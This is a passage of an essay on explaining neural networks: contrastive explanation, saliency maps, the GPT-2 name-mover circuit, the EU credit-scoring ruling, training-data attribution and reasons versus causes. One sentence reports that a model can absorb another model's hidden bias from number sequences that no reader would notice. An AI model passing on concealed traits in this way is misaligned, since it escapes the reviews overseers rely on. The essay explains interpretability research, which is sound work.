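- The relevance relation determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. She may want to know what caused something, for instance, or what purpose it serves.

Often only the stress shows which contrast class is meant. "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" asks why it wasn't someone else, while "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" asks why he didn't choose another fruit. A correct answer cites a fact that bears the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class. The question also assumes that the topic is true and that every alternative is false. If either assumption is wrong, the proper response is to correct the person asking instead of answering.

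Van Fraassen used a story about a tower to apply the relevance relation to the flagpole problem. The tower's owner built it just high enough that its shadow at sunset would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman. If someone asks what purpose the height served, the shadow does explain it.

Peter Lipton (1990) added that a good explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q didn't happen. His example is paresis, a brain disease that only people with syphilis get, and only a minority of them. If Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't, a good explanation is that only Jones had syphilis. This doesn't explain why Jones got paresis rather than Doe, who also had syphilis. Syphilis doesn't make paresis likely, so the first explanation is good even though it doesn't show that Jones's illness was to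 be expected.

### One label and two contrasts

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask why the four-pixel network labels (10, 60, 30, 90) "alike". Ana has just seen it label (40, 40, 30, 90) "not alike", and Ben has just seen it label (10, 60, 30, 30) "not alike".

Ana needs to know that the first two pixels of her image don't match, because in the other image they do. That wouldn't help Ben, since both of his images begin with 10 and 60. He needs to know that the last two pixels don't match. Ana and Ben want the same kind of answer about the same label on the same image, but they have different contrast classes. The full rule, that neither pair matches, covers both cases but tells each of them slightly more than they need.

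If a third person asks why this image came out "alike" when (5, 5, 200, 200) didn't, the question has no correct answer, because (5, 5, 200, 200) also came out "alike".

For a classifier with many labels, comparing labels is more natural than comparing images. In ResNet-50 and most similar networks, the score for each label is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer. The table below uses made-up figures to show how parts of a photograph might contribute to the scores for three labels.

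| Part of the photograph | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Goldfish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Slit pupils | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa in the background | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | −3 |

"Cat" scores 4 points higher than "dog", and all 4 come from the pupils. It scores 13 points higher than "goldfish", of which 7 come from the fur, 4 from the pupils and 2 from the sofa. The fur adds more to the score for "cat" than anything else does, but it does not help explain why the label was "cat" rather than "dog". It adds just as much to the score for "dog", so it does not meet Lipton's condition.

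The comparison also fits the way classifiers calculate probabilities. They usually convert scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which makes the probability of "cat" divided by that of "dog" equal to e raised to the difference between their scores. Here the difference is 4, so "cat" is about 55 times as probable as "dog". Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

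### Which causes people mention

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether people explain things to one another this way. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, most of them on everyday explanations of particular events. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. After a house fire, for example, people mention the faulty cable but not the oxygen, although the fire needed both.

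Miller also finds that people care whether an explanation is true and likely, but that citing a statistical pattern satisfies them less than citing a cause. So someone who asks why a photograph was labeled "cat" won't be content to hear that most photographs with fur get that label. Miller's other main finding is that explaining is social. The person explaining has to guess what the listener already believes, and shapes the answer to fit.

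These findings should make an engineer's job easier in one way, because a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, credits Lipton with this point. Explaining an event this way requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

But Miller's findings describe what people do, and he notes that cognitive biases affect which causes they select. An explanation can therefore satisfy people because it fits those biases. He also thinks experts are badly placed to judge which explanations will help ordinary users, and he criticises explainable AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions.

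### Saliency maps and the husky that might be a flute

One popular way to explain an image label is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that mattered to it. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the simplest method, which is to run the network on the photograph, pick a label, and calculate for each pixel how much the label's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, and the map shows its value at every pixel.

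The four-pixel network shows how narrow a question this answers. For images close to (10, 60, 30, 90), the total before the last ReLU is 0.01 times the gap between the last two pixels minus 1.99 times the gap between the first two. A map of this total would colour the first two pixels 199 times as strongly as the last two. Yet the rule treats the two pairs alike, and Ben's image shows that changing the last pixel alone can change the label. The gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, and Ben's contrast involves a large one. A map of the final output would be blank, because the total is negative, ReLU turns it into 0, and no tiny change can make it positive. The textbook chapter calls this the saturation problem.

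Other methods compare the photograph with a reference image, such as a plain grey one, and divide the difference in score among the pixels. The result depends heavily on the reference. In the toy network, using Ana's second image as the reference would give all the credit to the first two pixels, and using Ben's would give it all to the fourth. The reference image is a contrast class, although people who pick grey by default may not think of it as one.

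A map can also be hard to believe. In one of the chapter's examples, a network gives the label "greyhound" to a photograph of a dog guarding a book, and a method called Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The method might be faulty, or the network might really have used the book, and nobody has a correct map to check against.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a criticism that would hold even for a perfectly accurate map. Rudin shows one photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show where in the photograph the network found relevant information but not how it used that information, so they can't explain why it chose "husky". In the made-up table above, a map for "cat" and a map for "dog" would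 both colour the fur most strongly. Rudin adds that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

An obvious remedy is to subtract one map from the other. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues tried this with several existing methods in *CDeepEx* and mostly got poor results. Their own method looks for the smallest change to an image that would leave the network undecided between the label it gave and a rival that the user names. To keep the changed image realistic, the method searches among images that a second network can generate. It also requires every other label to stay less likely than these two, because otherwise the search often moved towards a third label.

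For a handwritten 4 that might have been a 9, the method highlights the gap at the top of the digit, which a 9 would close. It can also find faults in a classifier. Feghahati and colleagues trained a network on digits after adding a small grey square to the corner of every 8. When they asked why other digits weren't 8s, their method drew the missing square, but the other methods they compared didn't.

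They also report that a network they had trained to tell blonde women from dark-haired ones was using eye colour. This may be somewhat overstated, because in the example they plot, brightening a dark-haired woman's eyes raises the probability of "blonde" only within a range of roughly 4% to 8%. The network was presumably using other things too. They acknowledge that their approach is limited because it finds one change that would affect the label when there may be many others.

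### Mary rather than John

Contrast also determines what some of the best-known work in mechanistic interpretability explains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next, and here "Mary" should score highest. (Strictly, the model scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but all the names in the study are single tokens.)

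Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting John's score from Mary's. Across 100,000 similar sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They then looked for the parts of the model that produce this difference.

Wang and colleagues examined the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which move information from one position in the text to another. To test a head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. This is similar to the swaps in the four-pixel network. If the gap between Mary and John shrank, the head had been helping to produce it.

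They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads that carries out a short procedure:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and record where.
2. Others use this record to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. The last group, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit, the circuit still produced 87% of the original difference between the two names' scores. The circuit also suggests a way to trick the model, because if the model avoids names that occur twice, a second "Mary" should confuse it. John scored higher than Mary 0.7% of the time in the original sentences, and adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised this to 23%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this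 trick without the circuit.

The circuit is probably an incomplete explanation even for the question it was meant to answer. Disabling all three name movers reduced the difference by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over their function. A search for weak points also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

But someone may want to know why the model produced a name at all, rather than "the" or "him", and the circuit doesn't explain that. This measurement tracks the gap between the scores for Mary and John, so it can't detect anything that raises the scores of all names equally. The replacement sentences don't help, because they still have the grammar of someone giving something to somebody. A head that only prepares the model for a name therefore does much the same in both versions, and exchanging its output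 in one for its output in the other changes little. Wang and colleagues intended this, and say that their method removes information about which name a head outputs but keeps "the fact that a head is outputting a name".

The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of sentences, but the probability of "Mary" averages only 49%, so about half goes to other words, which the comparison leaves out. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The accuracy may be lower because "Mary" had to be more probable than every other word to count as correct, though differences between the sentences might also account for it. To explain why a name came next, a researcher could start again by subtracting the score of "the" from the average score of all names, for example, and using replacement sentences in which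 a name would be out of place.

### Whether a formula counts as an explanation in law

The question of who is asking has also come before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer's credit standing and found it insufficient. An administrative court in Vienna held that the customer was entitled to, among other things, the data behind the score and the mathematical formula that produced it, according to the Swiss legal site CDBF.

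The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The CJEU decided what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). According to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The customer must be able to see which personal data the company used, and the Court suggested that the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

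So the Court rejected something very like a full trace and preferred the kind of answer Ana and Ben wanted, because the customer must be able to understand the decision and challenge it. An accountant hired to check the sums would have different needs. The Court also decided that trade secrets don't automatically excuse a company from disclosure. A company that objects must give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling can't settle the philosophical dispute, because judges decide what companies owe their customers rather than what an explanation is, but it does show that the dispute has practical consequences.

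Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. When an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right may or may not be in force yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not cover it.

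### Explanations that people can use

The most radical version of this view defines explainability by what people can do with a system. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system is explainable to the extent that its users can probe it, coordinate around it and repair its behaviour. In their view, neither fluent text nor access to the inner workings is enough.

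Their main example is an imaginary clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first the staff use a simple score:

- 1 point for an abnormal ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity
- 1 point for a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases
- half a point if the patient is over 65
- minus 1 point if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart

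A patient with 2 points or more goes to the specialist. A nurse enters an abnormal ECG and an age over 65, which give 1.5 points, so the patient waits. When the troponin result comes back high, she changes only that entry, the score rises to 2.5, and the patient goes to the specialist. If a doctor asks why, the nurse can point to the ECG and the troponin, and anyone can check that the patient would still be waiting without the high troponin result.

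Later the clinic adds a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives sensible-sounding reasons. The doctor asks what it would recommend if only the troponin changed to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, and that it would still lean towards the specialist. Each answer is plausible, but the doctor can't rely on the chatbot to act consistently with any of them, because no fixed rule connects its stated reasons to its recommendations.

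Pafla and colleagues wrote both halves of this story, so it illustrates their view but doesn't test it. They limit their claim to open-ended chat, and they expect that larger models could become explainable in their sense if users could inspect and edit some of the intermediate steps. Their example also seems to show that people can use a system without understanding it. The clinic's staff can see from the score what follows from each entry, but not why being over 65 is worth half a point. They can also use it to answer Woodward's what-if questions only for the four entries that its designers provided.

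Pafla and colleagues also object to looking for explanations inside a language model. Researchers who do so have to group its activity into units that people can name, and they may then mistake their own categories for discoveries about the model. This is a real danger, but experiments offer some protection because researchers can't choose the results, even when the categories are their own. In the four-pixel network, a single swap refuted the plausible claim about b3.

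### The objection that this makes explanation subjective

If the right explanation depends on what somebody has in mind, any answer may seem right for someone. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a version of this objection against van Fraassen in 1987. They argued that he had put no real limits on the relevance relation, so someone could choose astrological influence, and the positions of the planets at a person's birth would then explain the date of their death.

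The usual reply is that people choose the question but not the answer. "How far is it to Vienna?" can't be answered without a starting point, but distances aren't a matter of opinion. Similarly, Ana can compare her image with any other she likes. If she chooses (40, 40, 30, 90) and asks which difference between the pixels caused the difference in the labels, the answer is that the first pair matches in one image and not in the other. If she thinks the fourth pixel was responsible, she is wrong, whatever her interests are.

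This reply works only if something rules out explanations that cite the planets. In interpretability, nearly everyone assumes that an answer must cite causes inside the network or in its input, and that experiments can test the answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) come close to the view in this section. They argue that no single way of dividing a network into parts is the correct one, and that the most important level of mechanism depends largely on what researchers are trying to do. But they still judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and an astrological account would support none of these. The restriction to causes isn't part of van Fraassen's theory, so Kitcher and Salmon had a point against the theory as he stated it.

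Whoever chooses the question still has a lot of power. ResNet-50 ranks one label above 999 others, so each answer raises 999 questions of the form "why this label rather than that one?", and an engineer can choose to answer the one that makes the network look most sensible. A bank could truthfully tell a rejected customer that she would have got the loan with twice her salary, when correcting one wrong entry in her file would also have been enough. Her salary did make a difference, so the explanation is objectively correct, but it answers a question the bank chose for her.

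## The view that the explanation lies in the training

People who look for a mechanism, or for why a network gave one answer rather than another, usually start with the finished network. Some researchers think the most useful part of the explanation lies in its training. If a classifier keeps mistaking huskies for wolves, they would rather know which examples it learned from, what its training rewarded, and which of its abilities developed first.

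### A hundred lines of code and a million photographs

An engineer can define an image classifier and its training procedure in under 100 lines of code, each of which a student can understand once she explains it. Training then produces millions of weights. She can inspect any of them, but she can't say how they lead from a photograph to the label "cat". Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conclude from this, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, that for now people understand networks best through the rules by which they develop.

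Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that anyone will find a short description of a trained network's weights. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three simple rules never loses. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, although people have written instruction books about it for a long time. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any general principle. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that recognises balloons has to store such facts. Researchers had found it hard to compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed versions either.

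This view is nearly the opposite of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Lillicrap and Kording wrote a year before Olah and colleagues published the car detector, so some of their pessimism about looking inside networks is out of date. They accepted that someone might one day find a language in which trained networks make sense.

A bigger problem is that the recipe includes the data as well as the code. Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward sense, since a person who heard every image and label described would still not grasp the whole. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) likewise calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact". Someone who looked at each of the 1.28 million photographs behind ResNet-50 for one second, eight hours a day, would finish in about six weeks. That is less than the year or more she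 would need to read a single trace, and she would at least recognise what she was looking at. But she would forget most of the photographs and wouldn't know which ones had mattered for a particular label.

The hundred lines of code on their own explain even less about a particular label. Much the same code, run on chest X-rays instead of ImageNet, would produce a network that detects pneumonia.

### How a trait works and how it arose

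Biologists have long separated these questions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished four things that people may want to know about what an animal does. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI:

- Mechanism: what inside the machine causes the behaviour?
- Development: how did the machine acquire it, given its data, architecture and training?
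- Function: what purpose does the behaviour serve, or what are its consequences?
- Evolution: what incentives shaped the kinds of model that people now build?

A male chaffinch sings in spring because longer days change his hormones, and also because he heard older males when he was young. Both explanations are true, and a biologist who knows one still has to find out the other.

Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, thinks interpretability research has neglected how networks develop during training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, she recalls that Europeans once believed a bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. Only the history of the cuckoo's habits makes it clear that the bird is being duped. She suspects that many explanations of finished networks are pleasing stories of the same sort. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch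 How It Evolves*, she says that most of the field studies how a model works, while she wants to know "why it works that way".

Her favourite evidence concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one category, such as cats, and to little else. Networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming, which suggests that a network doesn't need them to recognise cats. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that later work identified these neurons as leftovers from early training.

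This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without cat neurons. It is weaker evidence about any one finished network, because preventing the neurons from forming produces a different network. A network that has a cat neuron may still depend on it for the answer "cat", and finding out takes an experiment on that network. Saphra replies that such experiments can mislead too, since switching off a neuron may disrupt other parts that interact with it. She recommends also checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly supports appear at the same point in training.

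### Wolves in the snow

In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. An existing network converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and they trained one more layer of weights on those numbers.

Ribeiro and his colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers next showed the students which patches of each photograph had counted towards the label. After that, only three students trusted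 the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

Snow was a shortcut, which Biderman and colleagues describe as a feature that predicts the right answers in the available data without causing them. Feghahati and colleagues created another shortcut by adding a grey square to every handwritten 8.

A trace of the run on the snowy husky, together with a few experiments, would show that the white background raised the score for "wolf". It would show the same thing if the twenty training photographs had fairly represented a world where wolves live in snow and huskies never do. One has to look at the photographs to learn that the sample was lopsided and that adding photographs of wolves on grass would probably help.

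The photographs aren't enough either. Someone looking through them might notice the snow, but there are so few that other differences, such as the animal's size in the frame or its eye colour, could easily separate the two groups just as well. Finding out which difference the classifier used requires examining the trained classifier itself.

The four-pixel network could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an engineer trains a version of it only on images whose last two pixels match. The rule "alike if the first two pixels match" then gives the right label for every training image. If training settles on that rule, the network will wrongly label (40, 40, 30, 90) "alike". The engineer can see from the weights that the network ignores the last two pixels, and from the training images why training didn't correct this.

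Ribeiro and his colleagues had deliberately chosen the training photographs to create the snow pattern, so they knew what to look for. When a network is trained on a million photographs that nobody selected for this purpose, someone first has to find the relevant ones.

### Tracing an answer back to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how one output would have changed if one training example had been absent. The direct method is to remove the example, train the network again and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example in ResNet-50's training set would mean training 1.28 million more networks, and in practice more, because two runs can differ by chance.

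Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive them by asking what would happen if one example counted very slightly more. Training settles where no small change to the weights would reduce the average error. Giving one example a little extra weight moves that point a little, and calculus gives the direction and speed of the move:

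change in the weights = −H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the error on that example with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. H describes how sharply the average error curves around the point where training ended. If it curves sharply, the weights barely move. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the output gives the effect on the output.

This is easiest to check on a model with a single adjustable number. Suppose it predicts a brightness, its training data are 10, 20, 30 and 100, and the error on each is half the squared difference. Training settles on the average, 40. For the last example, g is 40 − 100 = −60 and H is 1, so the prediction rises by 60 for each unit of extra weight. Each example has a weight of a quarter in the average, so removing the last one changes its weight by −¼, and the prediction should fall by an estimated 15. It actually falls by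 20, because the average of 10, 20 and 30 is 20. The estimate gets the direction right but only three quarters of the size, because it extends a rule for tiny changes to a fairly large one. With a thousand examples, it would be off by only a tenth of a percent.

For neural networks, training rarely stops exactly where the average error is lowest, and H often can't be inverted reliably. For ResNet-50, H would also have about 650 trillion entries. Barez and colleagues report that the original method performs poorly in practice. Newer versions address the more modest question of which weights would reflect the extra emphasis while staying close to the current ones and leaving the other predictions nearly unchanged. With further approximations, researchers have applied these versions to language models with billions of weights. Their estimates agree well with the answer to that question, but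 full retraining could give a different answer.

Other methods do retrain, but limit the computation required. One called datamodels trains many networks on random subsets of the data and records each network's output for the photograph in question. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset, and an example's weight is its estimated influence. TRAK, a related method, treats a trained network as a simple linear model, compresses the gradients and averages over a few networks. Barez and colleagues say that it matches datamodels with much less computation.

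TracIn follows the actual training run. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on some examples. If the step for a picture of a wolf in snow also reduced the error on the photograph in question, TracIn attributes that reduction to the wolf picture. It estimates the amount by multiplying the error gradients for the two images weight by weight, adding up the products and scaling the total by the size of the step. It repeats this at several saved stages of training, called checkpoints, and adds the results.

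Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse how much a training example influenced a particular network with what usually happens when someone reshuffles the data, leaves the example out and trains again. The answers can differ because examples that come late in training tend to have more influence. A photograph in the last batch may have strongly affected the network someone is using but hardly affected the average network trained on the same collection.

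Another method for language models is text matching. OLMoTrace takes a model's output and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can search trillions of tokens for a phrase much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. In one example, it traced parts of a short biography of Celine Dion, including the words "performing at a young age and gained". The match proves that the words were in the training data, but the model may not have got them from there, and a phrase like that must occur in many biographies.

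Text matching also misses training documents that influenced an answer but share no words with it. Barez and colleagues describe a request to translate a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. Influence functions pointed to a garbled article about a pop star's career that didn't mention dogs but alternated between English and Chinese sentences. It seems plausible that a model learns translation from such pages.

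As of 2026, none of these methods is dependable for the largest models. Barez and colleagues list as obstacles the errors that accumulate during training, the differences between runs, and the memory and computing power required. They say it is unclear whether influence functions can reliably identify the data behind an ability that someone wants to remove. The best check would be to retrain the model without those examples, but this is far too expensive for the models people are most curious about.

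Many of these methods have a deeper problem that better approximations won't fix. They score each example separately, as if the effects added up, but what one example contributes may depend heavily on the others. In one experiment from 2025, adding one person's details to the training data made a model about 7.5 times as likely to memorise other people's. Deleting personal details could also increase memorisation of the details that remained.

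It is easier to test how a model would differ if a whole topic were removed from its training data. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained three language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on differently filtered versions of the same data. Filtering out material related to biological weapons left models without the knowledge it was meant to remove. This is strong evidence that the knowledge came from that material, though it doesn't show which documents mattered for any one answer.

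### The same gap, one step back

Someone could object that a full record of training is just a much longer trace. The run that produced ResNet-50 passed about 154 million photographs through the network, counting repeats. Checking the arithmetic at 130 years per photograph would take about 20 billion years, even without the work of adjusting the weights. Anyone who finished would know what caused every weight but would be no closer to understanding why the label was "cat".

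Reading the training data is a better way to explain an answer than tracing the arithmetic, but it can also fail. Researchers have found that a language model trained on sequences of numbers written by another model can pick up that model's hidden bias, even though no reader would find the bias in the numbers.

A second objection is that the training recipe doesn't fully determine the resulting network. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, and a number called the seed sets both. If someone trained the four-pixel network on only the sixteen images of 0s and 1s, the data couldn't favour comparing neighbours over comparing the first pixel with the third and the second with the fourth. Which comparisons the network learned might depend on the seed, and the seed is arbitrary, so it would explain nothing further.

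Saphra and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that they fell into two clusters, one of which handled unfamiliar text better. To check whether one cluster was an earlier stage of the other, they looked at several checkpoints. Classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed to the better cluster. So the training recipe explains why there are two clusters, but not why a particular classifier ended up in the worse one, which somebody whose classifier made a mistake may want to know.

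Saphra regards these differences as useful. If a structure and a behaviour occur together across many runs that differ only in their seed, they are probably connected, which no study of a single network could show. Barez and colleagues report that abilities mostly emerge at similar stages from one run to the next, with some exceptions. Much of the development is apparently common to all runs, and a theory could cover that part without tracking each weight.

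### When and why particular structures form

Some theories of this kind exist for small parts of the process. One concerns induction heads, which help a language model continue repeating patterns such as "ABABA". In the models studied, they formed quite suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a passage.

The timing could be a coincidence, so the researchers tried to change it. An induction head needs information about which token came before each position, and an earlier layer normally has to supply it. The researchers changed the design so that this information was available from the start. Single-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Switching off the heads in a trained model could have shown only that the model uses them after training.

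Other experiments varied the training data, using artificial sequences. Models learned to use the earlier context only if items came in bursts and many were rare. When the items were evenly spread, the models stored the answers in their weights. The distribution of the data therefore helps explain why a model has one kind of mechanism rather than the other, and it is a cause that people can change.

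The most complete account is of grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. The usual task is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers took a trained network apart and found that it used trigonometry to add. They then examined checkpoints saved during training and found that this method had developed steadily over the long period when the network still failed on new sums.

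The explanation is that memorising and the general method compete. Training of this kind penalises large weights, and memorising more examples takes larger weights. With enough examples, the general method can therefore produce equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorising needs. The theory predicted that a network which had already learned the general method would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this. A full record of the original run does not contain that prediction, so the theory adds something to the record.

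It isn't known how far this extends. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large language models, and that researchers identified almost all the early signs of new abilities after the abilities had appeared. Even for clock arithmetic, the researchers could follow the general method through training only because they had already worked it out from the finished network.

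## Reasons, causes and what models say about their own answers

When someone asks a doctor why she admitted a patient, they usually want her reason, which is the consideration she thought counted in favor of admitting him, such as a high troponin result. They rarely want an account of her brain or her years at medical school. Some people want the same kind of explanation from a neural network. They would accept "it has slit pupils" as an explanation of the label "cat", because slit pupils are evidence of a cat. They would think a list of weights or training photographs answered a different question.

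The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished reasons from causes in *Intention* (1957). If you ask a man why he knocked a cup off the table, he may reply that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. What he thought he saw caused the accident, but he had no reason for knocking the cup over. He would have had a reason if he had been swatting a wasp. Anscombe held that an action is intentional when someone can sensibly ask "why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. She also thought that people know what they are doing on purpose without watching themselves do it, which is why we usually ask the person rather than a bystander.

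Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for an act must both count in favor of the act and cause it. Many philosophers of the time had concluded that reasons aren't causes at all. Suppose a man visits his sick aunt. He is fond of her and also hopes to inherit her house, and he knows that both are reasons to visit. If only the hope of inheriting made him go, then it is false that he went because he was fond of her. Davidson argued that in such a case the man has both reasons but acts only on the one that causes him to go.

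Davidson later admitted that even this isn't enough. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope realises he would be safer if he let go. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands shake and he drops the rope. His wish to be safe was a reason to let go, and it caused him to drop the rope, but he didn't drop it for that reason.

By these standards, a consideration is a model's own reason for an answer if it counts in favor of the answer, the model represents it, and the representation produces the answer because of what it represents. The classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf comes fairly close to having such a reason. Snow did count in favor of "wolf" in its twenty training photographs, and snow in the picture apparently raised the score for "wolf". Snow was a bad reason, but people also have bad reasons. If a faulty chip happened to turn "husky" into "wolf", the fault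 would be a cause of the answer but not a reason for it.

Some philosophers would say that to have reasons, a thing must be able to weigh them and give them up when they turn out to be bad, which the wolf classifier can't do. Below, "reason" has a weaker meaning that doesn't require this ability.

### Reasons computed from activations

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) try to calculate what each neuron is a reason for. They take up a proposal called propositional interpretability, which the philosopher David Chalmers made the same year. Chalmers wants researchers to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, states such as believing that it will rain or wanting to win a game, and ideally to keep a log of these attitudes in ordinary sentences. He concedes that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for this.

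Hornischer and Leitgeb treat a reason as something that pushes probabilities up or down. They pick a set of situations, such as images with their correct labels, and give each a probability. They run the network on every image and record the activation of one neuron. This list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector. They then multiply each situation's probability by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescale so that the total is 1. Situations in which the neuron is very active become more probable. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition A is

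strength = ½ × log(odds of A afterwards ÷ odds of A before).

A negative strength means that the neuron speaks against A. For a group of neurons, they add the vectors.

In the four-pixel network, this method picks out the layer where the network combines its two comparisons. Suppose the sixteen images whose pixels are all 0 or 1 are equally probable. The activation b3 is 1 in the eight images whose first two pixels differ and 0 in the rest, so it multiplies the odds of "the first pair differs" by e, which is a strength of ½. Its strength for "the label is 'alike'" is exactly 0, because the first pair differs in half of the "alike" images and half of the others. But the sum of b1 and b2 is 1 in all eight "not alike" images and 0 in the rest, so as a group they support "not alike" with strength ½.

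The output y is 0.01 for each "not alike" image, so its strength for "not alike" is only 0.005, even though it determines the label. Multiplying the weights that feed it by 1,000 would raise this strength to 5 without changing any labels. Comparing the strengths of two neurons can therefore be misleading unless we account for how large their activations tend to be.

To find out whether these reasons are also causes, Hornischer and Leitgeb altered activations in LeNet, an early classifier of handwritten digits, which they had trained to over 99% accuracy. For images of a given digit, they took the twenty neurons in one hidden layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the classifier then always gave a wrong answer. This isn't very surprising, because damaging any twenty neurons that badly might ruin the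 answer. It is harder to make the classifier output a particular wrong digit. When they did the same to the twenty neurons that counted most strongly for a chosen digit, the classifier output that digit about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits, which random damage would rarely do.

So these neurons come close to meeting Davidson's condition. But the researchers choose both the propositions and the situations, and the results depend on those choices. A neuron that detects snow counts strongly in favor of "wolf" if the situations are the twenty training photographs, but much less strongly if they include many huskies in snow. The method also can't find a reason that isn't among the chosen propositions.

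### Carrying the one

Asking a language model why it gave an answer seems easier than tracing its computation. People could ask some earlier programs for explanations too. Barez and colleagues mention MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that applied explicit rules and could show users which ones it had applied. A language model has no such list of rules to show. It generates its explanation one token at a time, like all its other text, so researchers have to find the causes of the explanation as well.

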